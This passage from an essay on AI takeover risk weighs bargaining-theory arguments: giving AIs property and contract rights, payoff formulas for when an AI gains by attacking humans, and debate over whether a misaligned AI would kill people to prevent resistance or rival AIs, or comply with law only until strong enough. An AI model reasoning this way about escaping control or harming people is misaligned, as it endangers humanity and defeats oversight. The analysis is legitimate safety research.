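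Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue when harmed, as corporations already can. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked, and then make another such deal. War would end this trade, so both sides would have more to lose by attacking. Ordinary contracts like these are small enough for courts to handle, but a contract not to go to war would be useless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. If AIs owned property, the law could also use fines to deter them from fraud or violence.

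With these payoffs, an AI gains 2,000 more by attacking peaceful humans than by ignoring them. If it discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, trade worth 100 a year to it would cancel this gain. It would still do better to attack if it expected humans to attack first. Trade can therefore make peace worthwhile, but each side also has to trust that the other finds peace worthwhile.

One objection is that people may soon have little to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer that people could keep a comparative advantage in some work long after AIs surpassed them at everything. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that this work will be worth any minimum amount, so the AI's gain from the trade could fall below 100 a year. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument covers only moderately powerful AIs, which are strong enough to have some chance of escaping human control but still run a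 real risk in a war. An AI that was certain to win and needed nothing from people would have no reason to trade.

Trade could also speed up the shift in power, since an AI could spend its earnings on more computers and factories. Salib and Goldstein consider this danger smaller than it looks, because both sides gain from trade. In the two-period example, if the AI later gave people the best terms it would accept, trade would have to be worth 0.05 per period to each side for people to prefer waiting. If it gave them only enough to keep them from fighting, trade would have to be worth 0.25, or a quarter of the resources in dispute. Contract rights could therefore prevent a war over a modest shift in power more easily than one over a shift as large as the one in this example.

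A commenter on the online introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* doubted that bargaining was the right model, having always imagined an AI disaster as more like a hurricane or an incoming asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. The objection is convincing for an AI far more powerful than humanity, but weaker for systems that still need data centres, electricity and customers that people control.

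The two proposals also differ over political rights. Salib and Goldstein think AIs probably do not need them, while Goldstein's own paper suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions. Votes would give AIs a peaceful way to defend their interests, but if AIs far outnumbered people, they could vote to take people's land legally.

### People as a danger to an AI

An AI might attack people even if it had no use for their land, because they could resist it. They could also build a rival AI, as Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?*. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought such an attack was the most plausible route to extinction. An AI only slightly more capable than humanity as a whole would have to guard against sabotage and competing AIs. Killing most people would let it plan its next steps with much more confidence.

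Greenblatt agrees that a weaker AI is more likely to kill people to secure its position, but he doubts that mass killing would usually help. He finds that killing people at the end of *AI 2027*, a published scenario of a gradual AI takeover, barely improves the AI's prospects. Killing them earlier would have provoked a stronger response and made the outcome less predictable, and the AI could keep gaining control without it. He also asks how much an AI would gain by killing 90 per cent of people instead of 30.

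Greenblatt points out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Critics replied that coup leaders want people to rule over and that an AI would not. He answered that rulers who live on mineral wealth need very few citizens, yet their coups do not usually involve mass killing either. Another commenter objected that such rulers still have to sell their minerals abroad and fear sanctions. An AI with its own mines and factories would not depend on trade in this way.

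Much of this disagreement is about timing. While an AI depends on people to run power stations and make repairs, killing them would damage its own supplies. Once robots have replaced those workers, the AI loses less by killing people, but it also has less to fear from them. The danger might be greatest in between, when the AI can manage without people but is not yet sure it could stop them. Soares expects this stage to be short because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

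Greenblatt thinks mass deaths would be more likely if there were many AIs in different positions, since only one would need to benefit from causing them. The commenter replied that the strength of the leading AI matters more than the number of AIs.

In a 2026 comment on Greenblatt's notes, Levin predicts that either few people would die or nearly everyone would. He doubts that billions of people would passively let industrial growth kill them. If they saw that the oceans might boil away, they would fight back, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die while the rest survived, the AI would have to care just enough about people to avoid killing them during its takeover, but too little to mind killing them afterwards through pollution or heat.

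He adds that armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and deaths then rise sharply. He compares the outcomes to those of airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal accidents kill everyone on board, and few accidents fall in between.

The comparison with airliners is weak because everyone on an aircraft crashes together, while people live in many climates and countries, and most wars, famines and epidemics have killed only part of the population. The comparison is more convincing if an AI is hunting down anyone who might resist. Industry could also do some harm too slowly, or too lawfully, to provoke an uprising. For example, people who had sold their farms to make way for solar panels might have no obvious moment to start fighting.

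Levin puts the chance of extinction, or of an AI keeping only a tiny remnant alive, at 29 per cent. He gives 8 per cent to outcomes in which between 1 and 99 per cent of people die, and 63 per cent to those in which fewer than 1 per cent do. These figures yield his estimate of 89 per cent expected deaths in a takeover if half of all people die in the intermediate cases and only the first two groups count as takeovers:

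(0.29 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 ≈ 0.89

The estimate thus seems to leave out takeovers in which hardly anyone dies. If such takeovers had a further 10 per cent chance, the expected share of people killed in a takeover would fall to about 70 per cent. This is still well above Greenblatt's estimate of about half, but part of the gap may come from different definitions of a takeover.

### Getting rich without breaking the law

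Another view is that a powerful AI would not need violence to get what it wanted. In an online debate about misaligned AI, one commenter argued that AIs could become vastly richer than people by selling their work. In this view, trying to take over the world would be risky, and AIs would not need to do it to protect themselves, because people would be too poor and slow by comparison to threaten them.

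Fearon's range shows when this argument holds. Suppose an AI owns a share w of all wealth, people own the rest, and a war would cost the AI c. If it would win with probability p and lose everything otherwise, it gains by attacking only if:

p − c > w

If a war would cost an AI 2 per cent of all wealth and the AI owned half of everything, it would need a better than 52 per cent chance of winning to expect to gain from fighting. If it owned 99 per cent, it would end up poorer even if it was certain to win, because the remaining 1 per cent would be worth less than the war would cost.

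Letting AIs grow rich lawfully is therefore safest if their wealth grows along with their power. Under present law, AIs own nothing, so one strong enough to win a war would have a lot to gain from it and no property to lose. This is a good reason to take Salib and Goldstein's proposal seriously. The proposal does not guarantee peace, because an AI could become stronger faster than it became rich, especially if competing AIs drove down the price of its work.

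The calculation also leaves out the danger that people pose to an AI. If an AI thought people might build a rival that took everything, even a tiny chance of this could outweigh what it would lose in a war. People who owned almost nothing might still not be safe, unless the AI could guard against them with fewer resources than a war would take.

The commenter offered another reason for AIs to respect people's property. If several AIs depend on the same laws, an AI that helps seize people's wealth has to worry that it will be next. The elderly could hardly stop a country from confiscating the savings of everyone over 80, but countries don't do this, partly because younger people would fear the same treatment later. Similarly, AIs may expect newer systems to overtake them. If the law gave people pensions or income from capital, AIs might uphold those payments along with the rest of the law,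 even if they didn't care about people.

Critics replied that misaligned AIs could obey the law until they were strong enough to break it safely, and then divide people's property among themselves. One critic noted that when one human group was much stronger than another and valuable resources were at stake, the weaker group generally did badly, even if the stronger group was divided. This critic doubted that all AIs would unite against people, but was very worried that wars between AIs could kill people as bystanders.

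The argument is strongest if power is spread among several AIs, companies and governments, none of which could defeat the others, and if some of them would defend people's rights. It fails if one AI, or a group acting together, could seize everything at little risk. The comparison with the elderly is also imperfect because people expect to grow old, while AIs don't expect to become human. AIs worried about their own property could agree on a rule that protected outdated AIs but not people.
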